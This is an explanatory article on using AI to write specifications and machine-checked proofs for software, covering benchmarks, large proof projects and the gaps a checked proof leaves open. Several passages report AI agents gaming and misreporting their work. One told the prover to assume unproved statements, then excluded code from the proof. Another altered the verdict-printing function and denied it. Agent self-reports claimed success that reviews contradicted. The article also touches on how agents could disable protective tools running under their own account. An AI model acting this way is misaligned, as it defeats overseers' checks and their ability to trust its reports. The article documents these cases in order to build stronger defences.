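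In one example, the original step was that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 45, which is right because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by nine. The false copy had 51 in place of 45. Kimina, a model trained for this kind of translation, kept the 51 but declared x a natural number. No natural number makes 3^x equal 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the translated statement is vacuously true and a proof checker will accept it.

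All four of the specially trained translators often made silent corrections, and the one best at translating true steps generally made the most. Cornish and colleagues think this is a side effect of training models to produce provable statements. Four general-purpose models did it much less. *LeanSide* (2026) reports a similar weakness in its system for translating students' proofs. Experts judged the translations unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones. A small specialised model may therefore be a good choice for writing proofs but a poor one for writing the statements.

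Faulty code can mislead an AI that is writing a specification for it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models 903 faulty C programs, each with a description of what the program should do, without telling the models that the programs were faulty. Each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the programs.

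Most of the failures were safe because the faulty program still did not pass. GPT-5.5's specifications let 33 of the 903 programs pass, and those from the smaller GPT-5.4-mini let 83 pass. In some of these cases the specification was too weak to expose the fault, but more often the model had copied the program's wrong behaviour into it. An AI that made this mistake with the message program might notice that nothing checks n, conclude that n must always be small, and write that down as an assumption. The researchers had turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so current models should do better when used normally.

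### Describing large systems

Contest programs are short, but critical software often involves many machines or processes working at once. Engineers usually verify such a system by writing a simplified description of it, called a model, and checking whether the model can ever reach a bad state. If the model doesn't match the code, the result may not hold for the system.

*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can write these models. Its eleven systems range from a 175-line queue to more than 5,000 lines of ZooKeeper, which helps groups of servers coordinate. The AI reads the code and writes a model in TLA+, a language for describing such systems. The test checks whether the model is grammatical, runs, matches the recorded behaviour of the real code, and has the properties the system needs.

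*Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, an article on the website of SIGOPS, a professional group for operating systems researchers, gives results from 2026. Leading AI models scored nearly 100% on grammar, but averaged about 46% on matching the code and 41% on the required properties. When the researchers asked Claude to describe Etcd, a database that uses a method called Raft to keep its copies in agreement, its answer was very close to the specification in the original Raft paper and included little about how Etcd itself works. Claude Sonnet's model of ZooKeeper kept every vote a server had cast, whereas the real code replaces the old vote with the new one, so an election could have a different result in the model than in the real system.

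These scores come from language models used on their own. Specula, a specialised agent the same researchers have since built, gets full marks for both matching the code and meeting the required properties. So AI can now describe these eleven systems well, at least in their recorded behaviour. But if the code is faulty, an accurate description will include the fault. The researchers supplied the required properties themselves, and somebody would have to decide what they are for a new system.

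### Checking the specification

The obvious way to check a specification is to ask an AI whether it matches the request. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3 Codex judge its own specifications this way, it approved 49 of 191 that their tests had shown to be wrong. Amster and colleagues suggest this happens because reading "sort a list" first biases the AI toward interpreting the specification as a description of sorting.

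The tool claimcheck uses two models. One translates the specification into plain English without seeing the request, and the other compares that translation with the request. In one case, the translation of a specification for removing the first item of a list described a program that returned everything except the *last* item, and the second model caught the mistake.

The researchers tried claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of requests and specifications in four formal languages. A third of the specifications were reworded without changing their meaning, so that a judge couldn't score well just by noticing edits. The score was the average of the percentage of faithful specifications the judge accepted and the percentage of unfaithful ones it rejected. A single judge that saw both texts scored 80 to 84, depending on the language, and claimcheck scored 8 to 10 points more. A version of the tool made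 little difference with the strongest judge they tried, which scored above 91 by itself. Translating back is therefore most useful with weaker judges, though it also gives people who can't read the formal language something to check. All the specifications were short, and the researchers don't know how well the method works on long ones.

Specifications that researchers use as the right answers can be wrong. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) picked out 61 of 762 such specifications as suspicious and found probable defects in 36 of them. After they repaired one of these, 10 of the 11 AI-written specifications that had disagreed with it were equivalent to the corrected version.

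### Reading the specification instead of the code

Supporters of verification reasonably reply that a person needs to read only the specification, which is much shorter than the code or the proof. Buterin's advice to read only the statement that a model has proved depends on this argument.

The reply works very well for memory safety, where the same short statement covers thousands of programs and many experts can examine it. It is less reliable elsewhere. In SysMoBench, an AI-written model of 5,360 lines of ZooKeeper code took 141 lines, but a model of a simple 186-line lock took 219. A specification saves the most reading when complicated code has a simple purpose, such as sorting a list quickly. When the purpose is itself a long list of rules, as in a network protocol, the specification has to repeat them.

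Careful readers can also miss gaps in short specifications. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a two-line specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list meets it. A reader can check that both lines are correct without noticing that neither requires the result to include every common element.

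A familiar term can also have a different meaning in a formal language. One of the statements in Zhang and colleagues' study concerned a set of matrices that contains the inverse of each of its members. Some matrices have no inverse, but Lean's mathematics library defines the inverse of such a matrix as a matrix of zeros. This makes the translated statement false, although the original was true because the textbook assumed that every matrix in the set had an inverse. Three human reviewers gave the translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

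Philipp reports the clearest case from security software, in which an AI agent wrote a program for SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to distant computers. At the start of a connection, both sides compute encryption keys by hashing four pieces of data in a fixed order, but the agent swapped two of them. The program still passed every proof, because the proofs covered run-time errors and nobody had specified the order. The opening exchange with a server running OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH program, also appeared to work because that part doesn't use the keys, but the first encrypted message failed.

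This mistake broke the connection and didn't let anyone in, but a specification can omit a security check just as easily. The mistake showed up because the other program was OpenSSH. Two copies of the agent's program would have computed the same wrong keys and communicated without errors. To find the mistake by reading the specification, somebody would have had to compare it with the published SSH standard and notice what was missing.

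People seem to judge examples more easily than formal statements. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The answer could be 1, 2, 3, 4 or, if the user wants every repeated number gone, 1, 3, 4. The tool TiCoder looks for such ambiguous cases and asks the user which result is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written programs they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small. A few examples can't cover everything a specification does, but they can show a reader what it allows.

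Listing every assumption separately also helps. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) found that most of the wrong programs its verifier accepted would have worked under some extra condition, such as a particular user account already existing. The verifier printed these conditions, so a user could see and reject them. An engineer who saw "assumes n is at most 256" beside the message program would have a good chance of spotting the problem.

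Hardening has an advantage here because old vulnerabilities make excellent tests. If the version of a program from before a security patch meets the new specification, the specification is missing something. Agarwal and colleagues' results show how much such tests can add. GPT-5.3 Codex appeared to get 77% of its specifications right, but the figure fell to 58% when the researchers tested them on invalid inputs and wrong answers. However, old vulnerabilities can't reveal a gap that no attacker or engineer has found yet.

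An AI that writes both the specification and the proof can also make the proof easier by changing what has to be proved. One of Philipp's agents, unable to prove some statements, told the proof tool to assume them and reported success. After Philipp noticed and banned this, the agent began excluding parts of the code from the proof. An AI can draft the specification, but a person should approve it, and the AI that writes the proof should not be allowed to change the specification or add assumptions.

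## Producing a proof and checking it

Once people have approved the specification, the AI has to find a proof and a checker has to accept it. The program that copies a message into a 256-byte buffer is small enough to prove by hand. In its repaired form, it works like this:

```
if n > 256: reject the message
i = 0
while i < n:
    buffer[i] = payload[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The buffer has 256 places, numbered 0 to 255, and i is the next place the program will write to. The claim is that the program never writes outside the buffer, whatever message arrives.

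A loop can run any number of times, so a proof can't follow each pass separately. Instead it uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. Here the invariant is that i is at most n, and n is at most 256. The proof has three parts:

1. The invariant holds at the start. The first line has already rejected any message with n above 256, and i is 0, which can't be more than n.
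2. The invariant survives each pass. The program enters the loop only if i is less than n, so adding 1 leaves i at most n. Nothing in the loop changes n.
3. The invariant implies the claim. When the program writes to place i, i is less than n and n is at most 256. So i is at most 255, which is inside the buffer.

The vulnerable program lacks the first line, so the first part of the proof fails. If n is 300, the 257th pass writes to place 256, just outside the buffer.

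Finding the invariant is the hard part, because a statement can be true but too weak to support the proof. In the repaired program, i never goes above 256, but "i is at most 256" doesn't work as an invariant. It doesn't rule out i being 256 and n being 300, in which case the next pass would make it false. The proof also needs the fact about n. Real programs can need invariants that relate dozens of variables, and Philipp names writing them as one of the main burdens of verification.

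To show that the program copies the payload correctly, the prover strengthens the invariant by adding that the first i places in the buffer match the first i bytes of the payload. When the loop stops, i is no longer less than n but is still at most n, so it equals n and the whole payload is in place. To show that the loop stops, the prover shows that n minus i falls by one on each pass and can't go below zero.

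That last argument can fail on a real machine. If the programmer stores i in a single byte, which holds only the numbers 0 to 255, adding 1 to 255 gives 0. A message with n equal to 256 would keep the program copying forever. The safety proof would still be correct, because the program would never write outside the buffer.

### How a checker verifies the proof

A proof file breaks the argument into steps, each applying one rule. One rule is that if a < b and b ≤ c, then a < c. To check the third part of the proof, the checker confirms that earlier lines established "i < n" and "n ≤ 256", matches them to the rule, and accepts "i < 256". This requires no information about buffers and no searching. If a step matches no rule, the checker rejects the proof. Proof languages such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle all pass every step through a small kernel that works this way.

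Other tools, including those for SPARK and Verus, rely on an automated solver for most of the reasoning. For the message program, the tool would use the solver to determine whether any i and n satisfy i < n, n ≤ 256, and i ≥ 256. If the solver finds such numbers, anyone can check them by substitution, but if it reports that none exist, it gives the reader nothing to check.

A solver can make that answer checkable by supplying a certificate. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an example with two unknowns, x and y, each of which is either true or false, and four conditions:

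1. x is true or y is true.
2. x is true or y is false.
3. x is false or y is true.
4. x is false or y is false.

No choice of x and y meets all four conditions. The certificate's first step is that x must be true, and it cites conditions 1 and 2. If x were false, condition 1 would make y true and condition 2 would make it false. The second step cites the first step and conditions 3 and 4. Since x is true, condition 3 makes y true and condition 4 makes it false, so the conditions contradict each other. Each step lists the lines it relies on, in order, so the checker can stay simple even when the certificate is very large. Some certificates in Philipp's tests took up several gigabytes.

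### Why the author's motives stop mattering, and where they still matter

This procedure does not depend on who wrote the proof. An AI that wanted to deceive people could submit a million false proofs, and a sound checker would reject them all. Kleppmann would therefore prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code with its bugs.

The protection covers only the property the AI has proved. A version of the message program could copy the payload safely and then send it to a stranger, and the proof that it never writes outside the buffer would still be valid. Philipp's list of possible attacks includes this as a "permitted backdoor", and the only defence it lists is reviewing the specification.

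It matters a great deal whether the AI writes only the proof or also the code. If engineers hand over a finished program and get back only a proof file, the program can't be worse than it was before. If the AI also changes the code, its motives matter for any behavior the specification doesn't cover, and somebody has to review the change like any other patch.

### What proofs used to cost

The seL4 proof, which took 20 person-years, is about 23 times as long as the code it covers. The proofs for CompCert, a compiler proven to translate C correctly, are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Dafny is a programming language that reduces the work by leaving much of the proving to solvers. Its users still often have to write the loop invariants, which most programmers have never learned to do.

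AI first helped with individual steps in a proof. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an expert's surprise that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could complete many complex ones by itself. The expert still had to act as its "project manager", deciding what to prove next.

The work had moved much further by 2026. AI agents wrote about 75,900 lines of code for Philipp's collection of security software in SPARK, everything except one hand-written module, and the proof tool proved 49,280 statements about the whole collection. A supervisor gave general direction and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs. Two encryption schemes and the SSH prototype together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. The solvers could not settle a couple of statements, so the agent proved those step by step in Isabelle.

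Philipp estimates that supervising the agent took 20 to 40 times less time than comparable work by hand. Supervision took about six hours for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a similar program and proof. The ratio is 40, or 20 after counting the time spent on review and on building up the agent's instructions. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative, which is fair, since it involves one program and one developer. The proof also shows only the absence of run-time errors, a much weaker property than the one the seL4 team proved. Even so, only a very large error in the estimate would cancel the time saved.

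### Anthropic and Theorem

In the largest published effort so far, an October 2026 project, Claude proved properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs fuzzers on open-source software. Each project supplies small test programs that pass the fuzzer's bytes to parts of the library.

Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 of these tests into theorems. According to EconoTimes, each theorem states that the compiled program exits normally for every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the test). For example, a test for a compression library might assert that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, and the theorem would then cover that too.

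The proof covers every possible input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a negligible share of them. The specifications took little extra work because they were based on fuzz tests that engineers had already written for their own use. Nobody had to ask an AI what each library should do.

Claude proved the theorems about programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor family with a fairly simple instruction set. Because the proofs are about the compiled program, they don't depend on the compiler being correct, and existing code doesn't need to be rewritten in a language designed for verification. But machine code consists of instructions that move numbers between memory and the processor and jump from place to place, without named variables or structured loops. The invariants have to describe all these moves and jumps, which makes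 the proofs extremely long.

A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the total at about 180 million lines of Rocq, 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. A program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 for each instruction. One parser with 391 lines of source code needed some 630,000, or about 1,600 lines of proof for each line of code, compared with 23 for seL4. The length of a proof no longer indicates how much human work went into it. Rocq's kernel checked all 180 million lines, so nobody needs to read them, which would be impossible anyway. Anthropic said the whole project took a few weeks.

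#### Flaws that the proofs exposed

A proof attempt can fail because the AI isn't good enough or because the theorem is false. When the theorem was false, Claude had found a bug. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library many programs use to read XML files. Google's fuzzers had already been testing the affected libraries, so the remaining flaws were presumably among the harder ones to find.

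This makes proving a thorough way to search for vulnerabilities as well as rule them out. A code reader can miss a flaw by looking in the wrong place, but a prover can't finish while a flaw of the relevant kind remains, so it has to deal with every route through the code, including the rare ones. Some of this benefit can come without a full proof. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had a model write a formal description of one of Anthropic's software packages, and that a couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of fixes. They add that this doesn't establish that the package is now correct.

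#### What Claude did not prove

The theorems have definite limits, and some of them matter a lot for security:

- They cover only the 239 test programs. If no test calls a function in the library, the function may still have flaws.
- They cover programs that run as a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory and with all their library code built in. Most real programs load shared libraries when they start, and many run several threads at once.
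- They don't require the library to give the right answer, unless a test happens to assert it. An encryption library with a missing security check could pass.
- They describe an idealised RISC-V processor and Linux system, and real hardware can misbehave.

Claude also failed to prove some of the theorems it attempted. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those theorems, along with the proofs for programs that needed no changes. Outsiders can run the checker on these proofs instead of trusting the company, which is rarely possible with a company's claims about its own model. They can't yet check the proofs for programs that Claude had to repair first. Anthropic may be waiting for the maintainers to install the fixes, since a proof of the repaired program would help an attacker find the flaw in the original.

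Two smaller demonstrations proved more than the absence of crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression code follows the published standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python. Python has no official formal definition, so the researchers checked their description by running more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and OpenNET attributes all of the roughly 850 differences to known edge cases.

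### Proofs for the machines people use

Few people run these libraries on RISC-V. Most desktop computers and servers have x86 processors, and most Linux programs on them use a standard library called glibc. The Anthropic and Theorem programs used a simpler one called musl. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a first attempt by the security company Zellic and its partner V12 to close that gap.

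Proofs are much harder for programs that use glibc on x86 than for those that use musl on RISC-V. To compare two strings, musl on RISC-V uses 14 instructions with four jumps, while the highly optimised version that glibc selects on Zellic's processor uses 316 instructions with 45 jumps. A glibc program on x86 also tends to run about ten times as many distinct instructions before it reaches the programmer's own code, and the proof has to account for what they do.

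Zellic and V12 started work in mid-September and published a proof in Lean at the end of October. It covers every run of one program, from when Linux starts it until it exits. Every run that reaches the programmer's own code ends in the specified way. The program may get stuck or crash during start-up, but the theorem limits what the program may output in that case. The theorem assumes a particular processor, a kernel that doesn't refuse certain memory requests, and no outside interference.

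This is a much smaller result than 239 theorems, and the program still has only one thread and built-in libraries. But it shows that the method can work despite the more complicated processor and library. Leip's post doesn't settle whether the method will become as cheap on x86 as it was on RISC-V.

In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) at Google and Google DeepMind proved harder properties of the library behind the messaging app Signal, compiled for the 64-bit ARM processors found in most phones. They proved, among other things, that an attacker who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages, and that a conversation can become private again after a break-in. People guided an agent in writing the specifications, then approved them. Other agents searched for proofs on their own, and Lean's kernel checked each proof against the approved specification.

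The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proof rests on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and the description of the processor. Those lines are a 250th of the length of the proof but three times as long as the seL4 kernel. The agents proved these properties of Signal's code as it stood, so they had no opportunity to hide anything in it.

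Anthropic and Theorem proved a simple property of many libraries, and Chaudhuri and colleagues proved much more demanding properties of one. The cost of proving the more demanding properties will probably fall more slowly, because someone has to work out what privacy means for each new protocol.

AI can also write new code and prove it at the same time. Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental cryptography library that language models wrote entirely in assembly, the human-readable form of machine code. It runs on six families of processors and covers every algorithm that a widely used Python cryptography package needs. For each algorithm, a Lean proof shows that the code computes the right result and that its running time doesn't reveal the secret key. Philipp had only measured the timing of ciphers, so this is an advance. Assembly is normally a risky choice because it is hard to review,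 but the library's developers could let the models optimise as aggressively as they liked, since a proof would fail if an optimisation broke either property. But the library is new, so people will have to choose to switch to it.

### Verified checkers for untrusted solvers

A small kernel checks proofs in Rocq and Lean, but SPARK and Verus depend on solvers, which are large programs that change often. Z3, the solver Verus uses, has had dozens of bugs that could make it give wrong answers. An AI that succeeds whenever the tool approves its work has an incentive to find and exploit such a bug.

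Philipp's second project, from November 2026, aimed to remove this dependence. AI agents, mostly running on Claude Opus 5.5, wrote checkers for the certificates that solvers can produce. A person decided what to build and reviewed each specification, and a block on the agents' editing tools then stopped them from changing it. No person reviewed the code or the proofs.

For most kinds of certificate, the agents wrote two checkers. They wrote the first in Isabelle and proved that whenever it accepts a certificate, the solver's answer is correct. The second, written in Rust and verified with Verus, does the same job much faster. Verus relies on z3, the solver that the checkers are meant to check, so the agents modified z3 to write a certificate for each answer. They then ran the checkers on every answer z3 had given while Verus was verifying the fast checkers. This isn't circular, because the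 Isabelle checkers don't depend on z3.

All 3,726 of z3's answers about 20 programs passed. Checking them took about 22 minutes on a laptop, slightly less than the original verification, so the extra assurance takes little time. But the programs were the three fast checkers and 17 of Philipp's own examples, and the certificate format was built with such code in mind. Other people's code might use features that the checkers don't support.

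The worry about solvers was justified, as the project also found errors in five of them, including z3, and in three existing proof checkers.

The agents' reports on their own work were much less reliable than the checkers. The project's description of how Verus turns a program into questions for the solver failed four of six independent reviews, although the agents' own tool reported complete success each time. In one failed review, the reviewer constructed a false claim that passed every check, because two parts of the system read the same unusual symbol differently.

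Philipp first instructed AIs to attack the system. Before the models' own safeguards stopped them, one altered the function that prints the verdict and then reported that it had created nothing. Philipp then tested the defences with deliberate faults. The checker rejected all five false certificates, but the tools around the checkers at first let through all seven tests that had been written to check nothing.

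An AI that can't get a false proof past the checker may instead try to change what people see after the check. The simplest precaution is to run the final check on a machine that the AI can't write to. Philipp's protective tools ran under the same user account as the agents, so the agents could have disabled them.

### Which code to prove first

Even proofs that are easy to produce need specifications, reviewers and maintainers who want the result, so somebody has to choose which programs to verify. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as the lower-risk choice, provided there is a concrete plan for people to adopt the verified code, since a proof protects users only if they run the version it covers.

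Parsers, the parts of programs that interpret data from outside, are especially good candidates. Attackers can send them anything, and "never read or write outside the input and the buffers" is a useful specification that is quick to write. For its trial, Runtime Verification chose a parser in the Linux kernel that reads descriptions of video cameras. Engineers found a buffer overflow there in 2008 and another memory error of the same kind in the same function in 2024, after attackers had used the second error as part of a method for unlocking phones. The company set out to rewrite the parser in Rust, show that the new version behaves like the old one, and prove that it is free of this kind of error.

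Cryptographic code is another sensible place to start. It is short, almost everything depends on it, and published standards already define what it should compute. Compilers are also good candidates because a faulty one can introduce mistakes into any program it translates, and CompCert showed long ago that a compiler can be proved correct. Verifying compilers becomes less urgent if more people prove properties of the compiled program directly, as the recent projects have done.

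Verifying the Linux kernel would clearly be valuable, but much harder. The kernel has roughly 40 million lines of code. At seL4's ratio of 23 lines of proof per line of code, a proof would take about 900 million lines, only five times what Claude wrote for Anthropic and Theorem. At the 391-line parser's ratio, it would take more than 60 billion. The range is too wide for either figure to be a reliable forecast, but the lower one suggests that the amount of proof may not be the main obstacle.

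Other obstacles look more serious. The Linux kernel runs many threads at once and controls real devices, neither of which the October proofs covered, and nobody has written down what all of it should do. The seL4 team also had the advantage of a kernel designed to be small. For Linux, proving exposed pieces one at a time, as with the compression code and the camera parser, makes more sense than waiting for a proof of the whole.

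### When the code changes

A proof covers one exact version of a program. Suppose a programmer makes the message program faster by copying four bytes on each pass, so that i goes up by 4. If n is 253, the program reaches i = 252, copies four more bytes, and sets i to 256. The old invariant, that i is at most n, is now false, so the proof fails.

The program still never writes outside the buffer. When it writes, i is always a multiple of four and less than 256, so the last byte it can reach is number 255. A new invariant that also states that i is a multiple of four would prove this. But on that final pass the program reads three bytes beyond the end of the payload, and those bytes could contain somebody else's data. Whoever repairs the proof has to discover that the old safety claim still holds and that there is a new problem, which they will see only if the specification also restricts reads.

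*So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* (Fedorin, 2026) treats proof repair as a separate topic for designers of such languages. Repairing handwritten proofs is continuing work, because the specialist who understood the proof has to be available whenever the program changes. AI can instead discard the old proof and generate a new one, and nothing is lost because nobody needs to understand the proof. People need to preserve only the specification, which in the OSS-Fuzz libraries is a test the project would have kept up to date anyway.

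Nobody knows yet how much work it will take to maintain these proofs over several years, because the large AI-written ones are only weeks old. Proofs about compiled programs may need the most upkeep. A new compiler version can rearrange the instructions even if the source code hasn't changed, and each processor family needs a separate proof. A proof about the source code avoids that work, but then people have to trust the compiler. AI-written code can also add to the upkeep. One of Philipp's agents wrote out the same logic separately for different versions of FrodoKEM instead of sharing it, so a later correction may have to be made and proved several times.

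Security repairs are the most awkward case. If someone discovers a flaw that the specification didn't cover, the maintainers need to release a patch quickly, but the patched program has no proof until the AI produces one. Waiting for the proof would leave users exposed to a known flaw, but until it exists, nobody has shown that the patch preserves the properties already proved. Most maintainers should probably release the patch first and prove it afterwards, at least when it is small. They also need continued access to a capable model, and the defenders who lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June had no say in when it would be restored.

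## What a checked proof leaves open

A proof checker that accepts the proof about the message program has checked an argument about a description of the program running on a description of a machine. An attacker deals with the real program on a real machine. Engineers use the name "trusted base" for everything that must be right for the proof to hold of the running system. It usually includes:

- the specification, which can have gaps of the kinds already described;
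- the proof checker, and the tools that run it and report its verdict;
- code without a proof, such as libraries, the operating system and the support code of the programming language;
- the description of the processor, including anything it leaves out, such as how long each step takes;
- in software that uses encryption, the assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve.

All of these have failed in practice.

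### Unproved code beside proved code

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip, the Lean FRO's AI-written version of zlib. Lean-zip's main theorem covers any data under a gigabyte. The experimenter had Claude attack the library over a weekend, after removing the theorems and documentation in case Claude gave up early on learning that the code was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of 105 million runs, and wrote 48 malicious files modelled on old zlib vulnerabilities.

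Claude found no memory errors in the verified code. With no information about the proofs, it described the library as "one of the most memory-safe codebases I've analyzed". But it also found two flaws that the proofs did not cover.

One bug was in the archive parser, which reads the list of contents in a ZIP file. The parser accepted whatever size the list gave for a compressed file. A 156-byte ZIP file with a listed size of several exabytes therefore made the program request more memory than the computer had, and crash. The ordinary unzip command avoids this by comparing the listed size with the real size of the file.

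The other flaw was in the Lean runtime, the C++ support code that compiled Lean programs rely on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 and uses the extra 24 for its own records. The largest total it can represent is 2^64 − 1, and a larger sum wraps round and starts again from zero, as a one-byte counter does after 255. If n is 2^64 − 1, the runtime therefore reserves only 23 bytes, and the program then copies data past the end of that space. Every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026 had this flaw, which is the same kind of mistake as the one in the clinic's booking form.

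The proof still has value despite these flaws. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article about the seL4 kernel, compares verification to a lens that focuses testing on the critical code that still needs it. Claude's results fit that description, since all the flaws were in the small part that nobody had proved. Repairing the runtime also helps every Lean program once its developers rebuild it with the new version.

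### The code that connects a proof to the world

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three research systems called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system keeps copies of data consistent across several servers, even if a server crashes or a message goes missing. The researchers found the bugs by reading the code and testing it with a tool that disturbed the network and the disk.

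Eleven of the bugs were in the shim, the thin layer of code between the verified program and the network or disk. Verdi's shim assumed that a client's request would arrive in one piece, so a request that arrived in two could crash the server. Verdi also used line breaks to separate commands, so a client could put a line break and a second command inside a piece of text, and the server would carry out that command. The proof covered what the server does with the commands it receives and relied on the shim to deliver the right ones.

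Two more bugs were in specifications, and three were in the verification tools. The worst of these was in NuBuild, the program that ran IronFleet's verifier and read its output. If the prover crashed, NuBuild read the first message, missed the one about the crash, and reported success. The copy of the prover that came with IronFleet always crashed, because its developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries, so NuBuild would report success for any program, even one that asserted something false. The bug was not in the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs.

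In eight months the researchers found no mistakes in the verified protocols, the rules servers follow to reach agreement. Users of four established unverified systems had reported 12 such mistakes in one year. Those systems are much larger and have far more users, so the totals aren't comparable, but protocols of this kind are notoriously hard to program correctly. A good explanation for the difference, from Fonseca and colleagues, is that a verified component can violate an intended property only if it contains a mistake and a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides the first.

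Most of the bugs came from a few hundred lines of code, a tiny part of the trusted base. The researchers built a set of tests that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had no shim bugs. Three prototypes are a small sample, but the lean-zip experiment showed the same pattern nine years later.

### The real processor

A proof about compiled code relies on a description of what each instruction does, usually taken from the manufacturer's manual. Processors sometimes depart from their manuals. In 2023 Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher at Google, reported that AMD's Zen 2 processors could leave data in a register, a small store inside the processor, after an instruction to set it to zero. A program that read the register could find fragments of other programs' data, including passwords. In a proof based on the manual, the register would have held only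 zeros.

The description can also be incomplete while the processor works as intended. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports a case in CompCert, the verified compiler. CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor left out the rule that a number in one kind of instruction has to fit into 16 bits, so the compiler produced instructions with numbers that were too large. The next tool rejected them, as CompCert's developers had expected, so no faulty program resulted.

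Most descriptions also leave out time. The seL4 team proved that, in a suitably configured system, one program can't get another's data through the kernel without permission, but their proof doesn't cover timing. Programs on one processor share a cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. A spying program can fill the cache with its own data, wait for another program to run, and then time how long each item takes to read back. The slow items are the ones the other program pushed out of the cache, which gives clues about what that program was doing. In 2014 David Cock and colleagues measured such leaks on seL4 and found that defences that had worked well on older processors were weaker on newer ones.

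Engineers can include timing in the proof, as Verified Garbage does for its cryptography. The result then depends on a more detailed description of the processor, which could be wrong in more places.

### Encryption and the factoring records

A proof can show that a program carries out an encryption method correctly, but it normally has to assume that nobody can break the method. RSA, one of the oldest methods still in wide use, depends on the difficulty of factoring. The owner of a key multiplies two secret prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone who recovers the primes can read the owner's messages or forge the owner's signature. Factoring 77 into 7 and 11 is easy, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to factor such a product when it is hundreds of digits long, or proved that no such way exists.

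On 19 September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit challenge number, and published both primes in *RSA-896* (2026). The previous record, 862 bits, had been set 16 days earlier, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs. The work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the equivalent of 30 GPUs running for a year, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026).

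This was an engineering advance that used known mathematics. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that a 2048-bit key, the standard size today, is about 35 billion times harder to factor by the same method. At Weis's rate, factoring one would take around a trillion GPU-years, so the record does not threaten properly chosen keys.

Better mathematics could lower that number, and there was some progress in autumn 2026. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, reduced the computation needed to forge signatures for 1024-bit keys and to factor them. Keys of 2048 bits remained secure. *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* (Ferreira, 2026) describes another attack, on RSA without the padding that most systems add to each message. This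 attack isn't very practical yet, though a government might be able to afford it.

If someone finds a fast way to factor large numbers, every proof about RSA software will still be correct, but the software will no longer be secure. The newer methods meant to replace RSA also depend on unproved assumptions. AI is now speeding up mathematics as well as proof-writing, so the fact that these assumptions have held for years is weaker evidence that they will keep holding.

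### When two proved parts fail together

A system can fail even though every part has a correct proof. Suppose one team writes the clinic's web page and proves that it never passes on a name of more than 64 characters. Another team writes the storage program and proves that it never writes outside its 64 places, assuming the name takes at most 64 bytes. In the usual encoding of text, a plain letter takes one byte but "é" takes two. A name of 40 such letters takes 80 bytes, so the page passes it on and the storage program writes outside its 64 places.

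Both teams' proofs are correct, but nobody has proved that the page supplies what the storage program assumes. A verifier that checks both programs together will require that proof. It can't do so if the teams use different tools, or if one team never wrote its assumption down.

IronFleet had a gap of this sort. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so programs that use a system like IronFleet generally expect it to carry out each request only once. IronFleet did so, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to remove the protection against duplicates, and the altered system still passed verification. They then combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single request could leave the counter at any number. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that the program using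 the system could handle duplicates itself. That design is reasonable if the people who write the program know they have to handle duplicates.

Assumptions can also be circular. Two programs can each be proven to answer every message they receive, but if each waits for the other to send the first message, neither will ever send one, even though both meet their specifications.

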